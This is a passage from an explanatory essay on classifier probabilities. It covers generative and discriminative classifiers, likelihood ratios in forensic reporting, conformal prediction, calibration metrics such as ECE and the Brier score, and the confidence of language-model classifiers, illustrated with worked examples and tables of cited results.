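The log likelihood ratio here is 2s/σ², so a variance that is four times too small makes every log likelihood ratio four times too large. Checking accuracy would not expose the mistake, because with equal priors both the wrong model and the right one classify a case as positive whenever its score is above zero, and both are right 69% of the time. The mistake matters more for a rare class. At a base rate of 1%, the same case has a posterior of 35.5% under the wrong model and 2.7% under the right one.

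Logistic regression would avoid this problem because it doesn't assume a variance. Given enough labelled scores, it would find the correct slope of 0.5. Defenders of the generative classifier can reply that its assumption is easy to test for a single score. If the standard deviation were 1, about 95% of the scores in each class would be within 2 of the average, but only 68% are. Temperature scaling with T = 4 would also repair the posteriors. Testing the assumption is much harder for images or texts, where no one can plot the distribution.

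### High density on unfamiliar inputs

Deep generative models, which are large neural networks trained to model whole images or texts, often give high density to inputs unlike their training data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, describe the standard example, which Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, gave higher density to photos of house numbers than to its own training data. In a later test, a random animal or vehicle photo got a higher density than a random house number only 6.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reports the same effect with another kind of model, and also with pictures of clothing as the training set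 and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images.

An input can have high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it will almost certainly never occur. Typical sequences have about 600 heads. Each is less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more of them. *SCOPED* (2025) makes the same point about a bell curve in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the center, but nearly all of its probability is in a thin shell about √d standard deviations away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the shell would be about 55 standard deviations from the center. A featureless input near the center would have a far higher density than any typical one.

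One explanation for why house numbers can get such high densities, reported in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019), is that these images have the same average as the training images but vary less, so they sit "inside" the training data. Suppose a model assigns a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, and the house-number images have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average log density is then higher than that of the training images by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 per number, or 1,152 for the whole image.

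*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input's likelihood is close to those of familiar inputs, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as a warning. The test worked in several of the difficult cases. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) attributes the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images partly to the single bell curve from which many of these models build their distributions. Replacing it with a mixture of several curves lowered those likelihoods, including for the house numbers. Other researchers divide the likelihood by that of a second model trained on backgrounds, or correct for how simple the image is.

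According to *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), Le Lan and Dinh showed in 2021 that density can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs even when it is estimated perfectly. Density depends on how the developer represents the data. If a developer replaces each value of a single measurement with its rank among all cases, the overall density becomes flat and no case looks rarer than any other. This weakens the argument that class models can spot unfamiliar inputs. Changing the representation does not affect the posterior, because it multiplies every class's density at a given input by the same factor, which cancels.

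The problem also seems to be much rarer outside images. Kim and colleagues tested a likelihood-based detector on 47 datasets of ordinary tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average score on the measure above was 85.8%, the best of 14 methods. They attribute this to tables having fewer, less correlated measurements than images. They count a case as a failure only if most other detectors do clearly better, so they don't count one dataset where this detector and most of the others did worse than guessing.

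### Classifiers built from language and diffusion models

Weak models of images and text long held generative classifiers back, but much better models now exist. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) train a language model on texts that each start with a marker for their class. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each marker, add up the log probabilities of the words, and choose the class with the highest total.

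For images, proponents of this view use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They add random noise to the image and have the model predict that noise, given each class in turn. They then choose the class with the smallest average error. The error stands in for the likelihood, which a diffusion model can't compute directly in one pass.

Li and colleagues studied shortcuts. If most photos of water birds show water, a discriminative classifier can do well by relying on the water and then fail on a water bird in a forest. A model of the whole image has to learn the bird as well. They compared their method with four discriminative ones on five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best discriminative result in each column. "Under shift" means accuracy on the worst-served subgroup, on data from a new source, or both.

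| Task | Under shift: generative | Under shift: discriminative | Usual data: generative | Usual data: discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 79.4 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| Blond hair in portraits | 69.4 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| Tumors in tissue from a new hospital | 90.8 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 95.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 35.8 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 52.1 |
| Toxic online comments | 61.4 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 90.6 |

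The generative classifier did best under shift on all five tasks, though the margin for blond hair was tiny. On toxic comments, the task closest to the message filter, it was nearly 11 points worse on the usual data. A simulation by Li and colleagues helps explain the mixed results. When the feature that truly defined the class varied little within each class, a Gaussian classifier put almost no weight on a shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it. When the true feature was four times as variable, the Gaussian classifier did worse than logistic regression on both usual and shifted data.

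Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, used a model that predicts an image piece by piece in any order, and averaged over 20 random orders. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, their largest model classified 81.3% of images correctly. The best diffusion classifier reached 77.2%, and DINOv2, a strong discriminative model, reached 82.7%. The new classifier was more accurate than DINOv2 on sketches (45.9% to 35.4%) and on noisy photos (65.2% to 50.0%), but less accurate on photos chosen because they fool classifiers (23.3% to 34.5%).

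Other tests found less robustness, so modelling the whole input doesn't by itself protect against shortcuts. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier based on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions. When the texture of the background changed, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 72.4%, and OpenCLIP's from 97.5% to 90.1%. The diffusion classifier adds up its errors over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object. The diffusion classifier was better at matching colors to objects. With natural-colored fruit, it gave one object the other's color in 64% of cases, against 87% for OpenCLIP. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found that its classifier, built from another type of image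 generator, lacked the robustness of diffusion classifiers.

Many of these classifiers also depart from Bayes' theorem. Sudakov and colleagues got 81.3% accuracy by averaging log likelihoods over the 20 orders, which gives only a lower bound on the log likelihood. Estimating the likelihood directly, as the theorem requires, gave 76.0%. Diffusion classifiers also do better with a simplified error than with the proper bound. Choosing the right class only requires the true class to score highest, but a correct posterior also requires the differences between class scores to be right.

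The difference between the classes' log likelihoods is especially sensitive to modelling errors when inputs are long. If the estimated log likelihood ratio for each word of a message is too high by 0.02, the errors add up to 4 over 200 words, which turns a true posterior of 50% into an estimate of 98.2%.

The evidence on calibration is mixed. *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (2021) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.33% for a generatively trained image classifier, against 4.18% for a standard one. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of text classifier, trained from scratch on nine datasets. With 12-layer models, the generative classifiers were more accurate when there were few training examples, and the advantage shrank as data grew, much as Ng and Jordan would predict.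 The advantage never appeared in the smallest models. On a dataset of movie reviews with five grades, the discriminative classifier was well calibrated at every sample size, but none of the generative classifiers was.

Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, replaced the average error with a vote, in which each of 501 noise samples counts as a vote for the class with the smaller error. Their classifiers were right on 84.5% to 86.1% of chest X-rays, compared with 85.1% to 91.6% for seven discriminative models. Stable Diffusion without medical training got only 48.8%, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 85.0%, and setting aside the 45% of cases with the most divided votes raised accuracy on the rest to 95%. The votes help to pick out doubtful cases, but a 90% share of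 the votes need not mean a 90% probability of disease. Classifying one image took 3.72 seconds on a high-end chip, and the time grows with the number of classes because the model runs separately for each one.

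## The view that the prior should be left to the user

Both views so far build a prior into the system, either through the class proportions in the training data or as an explicit number. Supporters of the third view, many of whom work in forensic science, would leave it out. An examiner who compares the voice on a ransom call with a suspect's voice can tell how well the recordings match, but doesn't know whether the suspect has an alibi. Weighing that other evidence is the court's job. So the examiner, or the machine, should leave the prior odds to the court and report only a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recordings are if the suspect made the call than if someone else did.

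Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, describe this division of labor with an idealized model of a trial. The court should convict if the posterior odds of guilt exceed the cost of a false conviction divided by the cost of a false acquittal. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives

likelihood ratio > (cost of false conviction / cost of false acquittal) / prior odds

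The court decides the prior odds and how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. If it considers a false conviction 1,000 times as bad and the other evidence gives prior odds of 1 to 10, it needs a likelihood ratio above 10,000 from the voice comparison to convict. With prior odds of 10 to 1, anything above 100 is enough. The examiner reports the same likelihood ratio in both cases.

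*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) lists the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the organizations that recommend this approach.

### From a comparison score to a likelihood ratio

The numerator of a forensic likelihood ratio measures similarity, or how well the item from the crime scene fits the suspect. The denominator measures typicality, or how often such an item would turn up in the relevant population. Two matching voices are stronger evidence if both are unusually high-pitched than if both are ordinary.

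Calculating both parts directly requires a model of the measurements themselves, which is hard to build for voices or handwriting. Many developers therefore reduce each comparison to a single score. They compute this score for many pairs of items known to come from the same source and many pairs known to come from different sources, then fit a curve to each set of scores. The likelihood ratio for a new pair is the height of the same-source curve at that pair's score divided by the height of the different-source curve at the same score, as with the exact blood sugar readings in the first section.

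A discriminative classifier can also provide a likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer fits a calibration map, such as Platt scaling, to 1,000 same-source and 9,000 different-source pairs, and it gives a new pair a 0.5 probability of being same-source. The posterior odds are 1 and the prior odds in the training data were 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio is 9.

Even a good scoring system needs calibration. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) reports that no method for testing whether two texts have the same author gives well-calibrated likelihood ratios without a separate calibration model. This includes the best neural networks, which output only a similarity score.

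### The likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio

A court can't check a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 against the case at hand, because the suspect either made the call or didn't, but it is possible to check the system that produced the ratio. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) shows that for a calibrated system "the LR of the LR is the LR". If someone treats the reported ratio as new evidence and works out its likelihood ratio, they get the same number.

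Suppose a system reports a ratio of 10 for each of two scores. One score occurs in 20% of same-source pairs and 2% of different-source pairs, and the other in 5% and 0.5%. The system then reports 10 for 25% of same-source pairs and 2.5% of different-source pairs, so the ratio for the report itself is 25/2.5, or 10.

For the general proof, call the score s, the reported ratio r and the prior π. The posterior is

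πr / (πr + 1 − π)

The posterior depends on s only through r, so someone who knows only r has the same posterior as someone who knows s. Each person's posterior odds equal the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. Both people have the same prior odds and the same posterior odds, so their likelihood ratios must be the same too.

The proof assumes that the system's model of the scores is correct. One can test this assumption on pairs with known answers that were not used to build the system. If the system reports a likelihood ratio near 10 for 500 of 10,000 same-source pairs, it should do so for about 50 of 10,000 different-source pairs. The test needs no prior because it counts each kind of pair separately.

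The property also implies that the reported ratios average exactly 1 over different-source pairs, so at most one such pair in 1,000 can get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A system that gives such ratios to 1% of different-source pairs overstates the evidence.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer show that if the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve for different-source pairs, they must also follow one for same-source pairs. The average is −μ for different-source pairs and μ for same-source pairs, and both curves have variance 2μ. This gives a calibration method that needs only the average raw score for each kind of pair and a pooled variance. They fitted it to 427,375 voice comparisons and tested it on about 10 million others.

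They measured the results by the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which is the log loss at even prior odds, scaled so that a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 has a cost of 1. The method's average cost was 0.375, against 0.376 for logistic regression. They don't recommend the method in general, because it is likely to fail when the scores don't follow bell curves.

Calibration can also fail when there are few pairs to learn from. Brümmer and Swart fitted score curves to recordings of only three speakers, which gave 9 same-speaker and 27 different-speaker pairs. With so little data, the usual method was overconfident. They reduced the problem by averaging each likelihood over all the curves the data might support before taking the ratio of the two likelihoods. They advise against reporting a ratio with a margin of error, because the court cannot use the margin in Bayes' theorem.

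### A simulation with known likelihood ratios

A system that always reported a likelihood ratio of 1 would pass van Leeuwen and Brümmer's test, so passing it doesn't show that the system makes good use of the evidence. To measure how much information scores lose, Morrison's *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios* (2015) simulates a population in which the true ratios can be calculated.

The population had 1,000 sources, each with its own average for a single measurement. These averages followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and items from one source varied around its average with a standard deviation of about 1. Morrison used two suspects, with averages of 0 and 2, and compared each with 41 crime-scene items spaced from 2 below the suspect's average to 2 above it. He then drew 100 samples, each with 30 items from each of 100 sources, and used several methods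 to calculate likelihood ratios from each sample.

For the suspect with an average of 2, crime-scene items that measure 0 and 4 are equally similar to the suspect, because each is 2 away from that average. But 0 is the most common value in the population and 4 is rare. The true likelihood ratio is about 0.30 for the item at 0, which counts against the suspect being its source, and about 1.5 for the item at 4, which counts in favor. A method that uses only the difference from the suspect's average must give both items the same ratio, about 0.5.

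Morrison measured the error as the root-mean-square gap between the base-10 logarithms of the estimated and true ratios. An error of 0.3 means a ratio is typically wrong by a factor of two. The table gives the median over the 100 samples.

| What the method uses | Conversion to a likelihood ratio | Error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurements themselves | None needed | 0.050 | 1.12 |
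| Score for similarity and typicality | Isotonic regression | 0.072 | 1.18 |
| Score for similarity and typicality | Smoothed histograms | 0.088 | 1.22 |
| Score for similarity and typicality | Logistic regression | 0.124 | 1.33 |
| Support vector machine score | Logistic regression | 0.149 | 1.41 |
| Difference only | Bell curves | 0.192 | 1.56 |
| Similarity only | Smoothed histograms | 0.204 | 1.60 |
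| Score for similarity and typicality | Bell curves, equal variances | 0.281 | 1.91 |
| Score for similarity and typicality | Bell curves, separate variances | 0.552 | 3.56 |

Scores that didn't account for typicality did badly, and no conversion could recover the lost information. But a poor conversion did even more damage to a good score. Both methods that assumed bell curves failed because the distributions of the scores in this simulation were far from bell-shaped. Two other conversions had smaller errors than logistic regression, but Morrison still prefers it overall, because isotonic regression can follow the training scores too closely and smoothed histograms depend on how much smoothing the developer chooses.

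Some of Morrison's colleagues replied that the evidence can be defined as the score. Under that definition, the ratio of 0.5 is correct for someone who knows only that the two values differ by 2, and a system that uses only the difference can be perfectly calibrated. Morrison answered that a score is derived from the measurement and contains less information than it does. His answer seems right for a court, since the examiner has the measurement and so has no reason to report the weaker ratio.

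The ranking might not hold for real evidence, which is rarely a single number. In a harder simulation with four measurements and several clusters of values, similarity-only scores were slightly more accurate than the other methods. But even their median error was 3.72 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5,000, so none of the methods was usable.

Working from the measurements themselves may still become practical for more kinds of evidence. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, trained a model to do this on the chemical composition of 1,053 glass panels, directly minimizing the log-likelihood-ratio cost. The model's cost was on average 4.5 times lower than that of earlier models of this kind, though the best existing system did 1.5 times better.

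The result still depends on the examiner's judgment when the prior is left out. Two experts at NIST, the US standards agency, warn that likelihood ratios can let personal preference into testimony. Someone has to choose the model and the relevant population, and some examiners estimate the probabilities themselves. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how common certain features are were off by 20 percentage points on average. If an examiner thinks a feature occurs in 25% of people's writing when the true figure is 5%, the likelihood ratio comes out as 4 instead of 20.

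### Decisions without a posterior

A related position is that many decisions need neither a prior nor a posterior. For example, a platform can set its filter's cut-off to give a false positive rate of 5% without knowing how many messages are harmful. It can then expect about 50,000 false flags per million harmless messages, but it doesn't know how probable it is that a flagged message is harmful. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given false positive rate, flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most members of the class.

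Another option is the minimax rule, which minimizes the worst possible error rate. The scores in the derivation of Platt's formula average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. For these scores, a cut-off of 0 misclassifies 15.9% of each class, so the overall error is 15.9% whatever the base rate. Any other cut-off misclassifies more of one class, which raises the overall error if that class is common enough.

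The minimax rule can make many more errors than necessary when the base rate is known. At a known base rate of 1%, the best cut-off is about 2.3 and the overall error is 0.95%, about a seventeenth of the minimax error. But if the base rate were 50%, the cut-off of 2.3 would be wrong 45% of the time.

The minimax rule also contains a prior. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) explains the geometry. For a fixed classifier, the overall error plotted against the base rate is a straight line. The lowest error any classifier can reach at each base rate forms a hill-shaped curve, and each fixed classifier's line touches the curve at the base rate where it is the best choice. The line that touches the top of the hill is flat, so that classifier's error is the same at every base rate. Statisticians call the base rate at the top the least favorable prior. The best rule for that prior is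 the minimax rule, so someone who uses it in this example acts as if they believed the base rate was 50%.

*Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) uses the same connection to train neural networks when the class proportions may change. Training first finds the best classifier for a given prior, then the worst prior for that classifier.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of a probability, with a guarantee that the set will contain the true class at least, say, 90% of the time. For the message filter, the set could be "harmful", "harmless" or both.

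Suppose a developer has 99 labelled messages that were not used to train the filter. The developer calculates a misfit for each message, such as 1 minus the score the filter gives to the correct class, and then finds the 90th smallest of these misfits. The prediction set for a new message includes every class whose misfit is no larger than that value. If the new message comes from the same population, the misfit of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the true class. This holds however bad the filter is, but a bad filter tends to give larger sets.

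Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that this guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases and not for any particular input. If 1% of messages are harmful, the sets could miss every harmful message and still contain the true class 99% of the time.

The guarantee can also be much weaker for the cases that matter most. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, consider a doctor who sends patients for more tests if their set contains both "healthy" and "sick". Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients get both labels. Their sets always contain the true label, so all 100 errors that a 90% guarantee allows could fall on the other 200 patients, making half of the clear answers wrong. Solomon and colleagues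 propose a method that limits the share of errors among patients who get a clear answer.

A change in the base rate can also invalidate the guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated three classes whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, while the inputs within each class kept the same distribution. The standard sets then contained the true class less often than guaranteed. The solution is to weight each labelled case by its class's new share divided by its old share, which here gives weights of 3, 1/3 and 5/3. The threshold is then the misfit below which 90% of the total weight lies, including the new case's weight.

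The guarantee holds again with the correct weights, but with estimated weights it holds only in the limit of large samples. So when the base rate changes, this method also requires the new one. Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider setting a separate threshold for each class, which doesn't require weights because the distribution within each class hasn't changed.

### Whether users can supply the prior

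The most serious objection to reporting only a likelihood ratio is that people may not combine it with a prior correctly. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that tested how lay people understand the strength of forensic evidence. A person's effective likelihood ratio is their posterior odds divided by their prior odds, so someone who moves from odds of 1:4 to 2:1 has an effective ratio of 8. Groups shown a likelihood ratio of 1 million often had a median effective ratio below 10. Other people make the opposite mistake and treat the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds, which ignores the prior. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy.

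Explaining what likelihood ratios mean doesn't seem to help people much. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of expert testimony with and without an explanation. If we leave out answers that the prosecutor's fallacy could also have produced, 7 of the 232 people who heard the explanation updated correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it.

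*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* studied how people use base rates when an AI advises them. Its 46 participants read that the common cold is the most prevalent human disease, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. They then diagnosed fictitious patients from ten symptoms, saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. Each participant did this 60 times with a model trained on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 times with one whose training data were about 90% dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

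When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one. So they relied less on the unbalanced model, but its advice still doubled their odds of choosing dengue over a cold relative to the balanced model's advice. They also came to choose dengue more often even before seeing the advice.

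The paper reports little base-rate neglect for dengue at the start, because participants chose it only 0.63 times as often as a cold. That judgment seems generous, given how rare dengue is in Europe. But the patients came from a synthetic dataset in which each disease was equally common, so using the stated base rates would probably have made participants' answers less accurate. The experiment also tested diagnoses, not likelihood ratios.

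The study does offer some support for keeping the prior separate. The unbalanced model's training data acted like a prior that dengue was very common, and participants partly adopted that prior without knowing it was there.

One common reply to the objection is to show the posterior for a range of priors, so that users only have to find their own row. For a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the chart might look like this:

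| Probability before the evidence | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

In studies by Nance and Morris that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, some participants got a chart like this with priors from 0% to 100%. Their average effective likelihood ratios were still too low. Another study used a plot of the posterior against the number of people who could have committed the crime, but its response scales were so inconsistent that the reviewers couldn't tell how its effective ratios were calculated.

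Another reply is that some of the apparent neglect is reasonable. Participants gave the same likelihood ratio less weight when it came from shoe prints than from DNA, perhaps because they doubted shoe-print analysis. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1% of cases, a reported ratio of 1 million is equivalent to only about 100. Some of the studies also exaggerated the problem by asking for whole-number percentages. Someone who can only answer between 1% and 99% can't have an effective likelihood ratio above 9,801, however well they understand the evidence.

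The arithmetic matters less outside the courtroom. A platform that receives a likelihood ratio for each message can automatically multiply it by the prior odds, but someone there still has to choose the prior.

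## Whether scores match observed frequencies, and what that says about one case

Anyone with enough labelled cases can test the calibration of probabilities from any of the three routes by counting. But even when a classifier passes this test, it isn't obvious what a score of 0.3 means for a single message.

### Counting in bins

Two cases rarely get exactly the same score, so analysts usually group cases into bins of similar scores. They compare the average score in each bin with the share of its cases that belong to the class. A plot of these shares against the average scores is called a reliability diagram. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high.

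Suppose a filter scores 1,000 messages that users have reported, of which 235 are harmful:

| Score | Messages | Average score | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

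The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |average score_m − share_m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and N is the total. The five bins contribute 0.020, 0.020, 0, 0.015 and 0.025, which add up to an ECE of 0.08.

When there are many classes, researchers often compare only the model's confidence (the score of the class it chooses) with how often that choice is right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that this leaves the smaller probabilities unchecked.

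Wide bins can hide errors. The middle bin in the table has a gap of 0, but suppose that 50 of its messages score 0.45 and 40 of them are harmful, while the other 50 score 0.55 and only 10 are harmful. The first group's scores are 0.35 too low and the second group's are 0.35 too high, so the errors cancel when the groups are pooled. Splitting the bin between these groups would raise the ECE from 0.08 to 0.12.

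Narrow bins can make a perfectly calibrated filter look miscalibrated. If a bin holds only four messages, all scoring 0.5, chance will often make one or three of them harmful instead of two. The gap between the score and the observed frequency averages about 0.19 in such a bin, compared with about 0.04 in a bin of 100 messages. These chance gaps don't cancel across bins because each one is counted as positive.

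The best number of bins therefore depends on the amount of data. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound under which the best number grows with the cube root of the number of cases, so a thousand times as many cases justify only ten times as many bins. Many researchers simply use 15 bins.

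### Scoring rules and the constant forecast

The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because they average a penalty over individual cases. If every message in the table has its bin's average score, the filter's Brier score is 0.133 and its log loss is 0.432. A filter that gives all 1,000 messages the base rate of 0.235 has an ECE of exactly 0, but its Brier score is 0.180 and its log loss is 0.545, both much worse.

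Ferrer and Ramos argue from cases like this that calibration metrics should not be used to judge the quality of a classifier's probabilities. A somewhat miscalibrated classifier can lead to better decisions than a perfectly calibrated one, and a proper scoring rule measures both calibration and how well the scores separate the classes. They would keep calibration error only as a diagnostic that shows developers how much a calibration map would help. In the example, replacing each bin's scores with its observed share would lower the Brier score by 0.011, to 0.122.

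They also hold that reporting calibration is of no practical use if nobody can change the system. This seems too strong, because a user who has seen the table can still read the filter's 0.95 as 0.70.

### Overconfident networks and changed data

Much of the current interest in calibration dates from 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were far more overconfident than earlier ones and proposed temperature scaling to correct this. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) describes how later work complicated both findings. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration gets worse when the data change, even when accuracy partly holds up. In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that Vision Transformers, a newer kind of image network, tend to be better calibrated than convolutional networks on data similar to their training data.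 Overconfidence is therefore common, but its size depends on the architecture and the data.

A 2026 analysis of graph neural networks explains how a change in the data can cause overconfidence. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts in a social network, partly from the features of each node's neighbors, which helps if linked nodes usually belong to the same class. A graph's homophily is the share of its links that join nodes of the same class.

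Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, studies a simple version with two classes, in which the network averages the neighbors' features and developers calibrate it on one graph and then use it on another. If the network's log-odds for its chosen class are t, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), but its accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−κt)), where

κ = (2h_t − 1)(1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)ρ) / [(2h_s − 1)(1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)ρ)]

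Here h_s is the homophily of the original graph, h_t is the homophily of the new graph, and ρ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. If homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and ρ is 1, κ is 0.2 × 1.64 / (0.6 × 1.96), or about 0.28. A prediction made with 95% confidence is then right about 69% of the time. A single temperature of 1/κ, about 3.6, would correct every score.

That temperature is hard to find without labels from the new graph. Bahi tested ways of choosing it on five public graphs after adding noise to their features. The table gives the ECE, in percent, for uncorrected scores and for temperatures chosen from labels on the original data, from a label-free estimate of accuracy on the new data, and from the true labels on the new data.

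| Graph | Homophily | Uncorrected | Original labels | Estimated accuracy | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |

Fitting one number to labels from the new data was enough to calibrate the network on every graph. The label-free method did worse than no correction on all five graphs. On amazon-ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%. The old temperature improved calibration on four graphs and worsened it on the fifth, and a user without new labels can't tell which case applies.

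### When annotators disagree

All these measures compare scores with labels, and for many tasks the labels are uncertain. If 70 of 100 reviewers would call a message harmful, the usual practice is to label it "harmful" by majority vote. A filter that gave a score of 1 to each of 100 such messages would then look perfectly calibrated, even though a randomly chosen reviewer would agree with it only 70% of the time.

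Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial dataset with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of the labels belonged to one class and 30% to another. They trained a network on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling with the same labels. The best temperature was 0.62, which made the scores more extreme. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the true proportions. Platt scaling gave almost the same result.

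The remedy is to fit the temperature to individual judgments. One randomly chosen judgment per case is enough, because 100 messages like those above would then get about 70 "harmful" labels and 30 "harmless" ones. On four benchmarks, two of them with simulated dermatologists' judgments, Tao and colleagues' best method reduced ECE by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling.

Dogah measured the same problem with the Brier score on two datasets. One has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photos. The other has 100 judgments for each pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second. For three models per task, Dogah compared a temperature fitted to ordinary single labels with one fitted to the full spread of human answers. Fitting to the full spread always gave a lower (better) score, but by an average of only 0.003 for photos, against 0.079 for sentences. For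 the language model BERT-large, the score was 0.318 with single labels and 0.265 with the full spread. Isotonic regression gave similar differences.

Part of the difference for sentences may also come from the data used to fit the temperatures. Dogah fitted the first to separate validation data and the second to half of the test set, so the second could adjust to anything else that distinguished the test sentences. Some of the models were also right only about half the time when choosing among three options.

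The right target depends on what the user wants to predict. If a platform's policy defines a harmful message as one that most of its reviewers would remove, the majority label is the truth, and a score near 1 is correct for a message that 70% of them would remove. If the score is supposed to predict whether the next reviewer would remove that message, it should be 0.7.

### Language models as classifiers

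A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A developer can therefore use it as a classifier without further training by asking a question and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. The developer can also ask the model how confident it is.

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared these methods using eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks had between 3 and 151 labels and included sorting bank customers' questions and checking facts. The table gives averages over nine of the models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score here covers only the chosen label.

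| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.723 | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Token probabilities of the full label | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Token probability of a single letter | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
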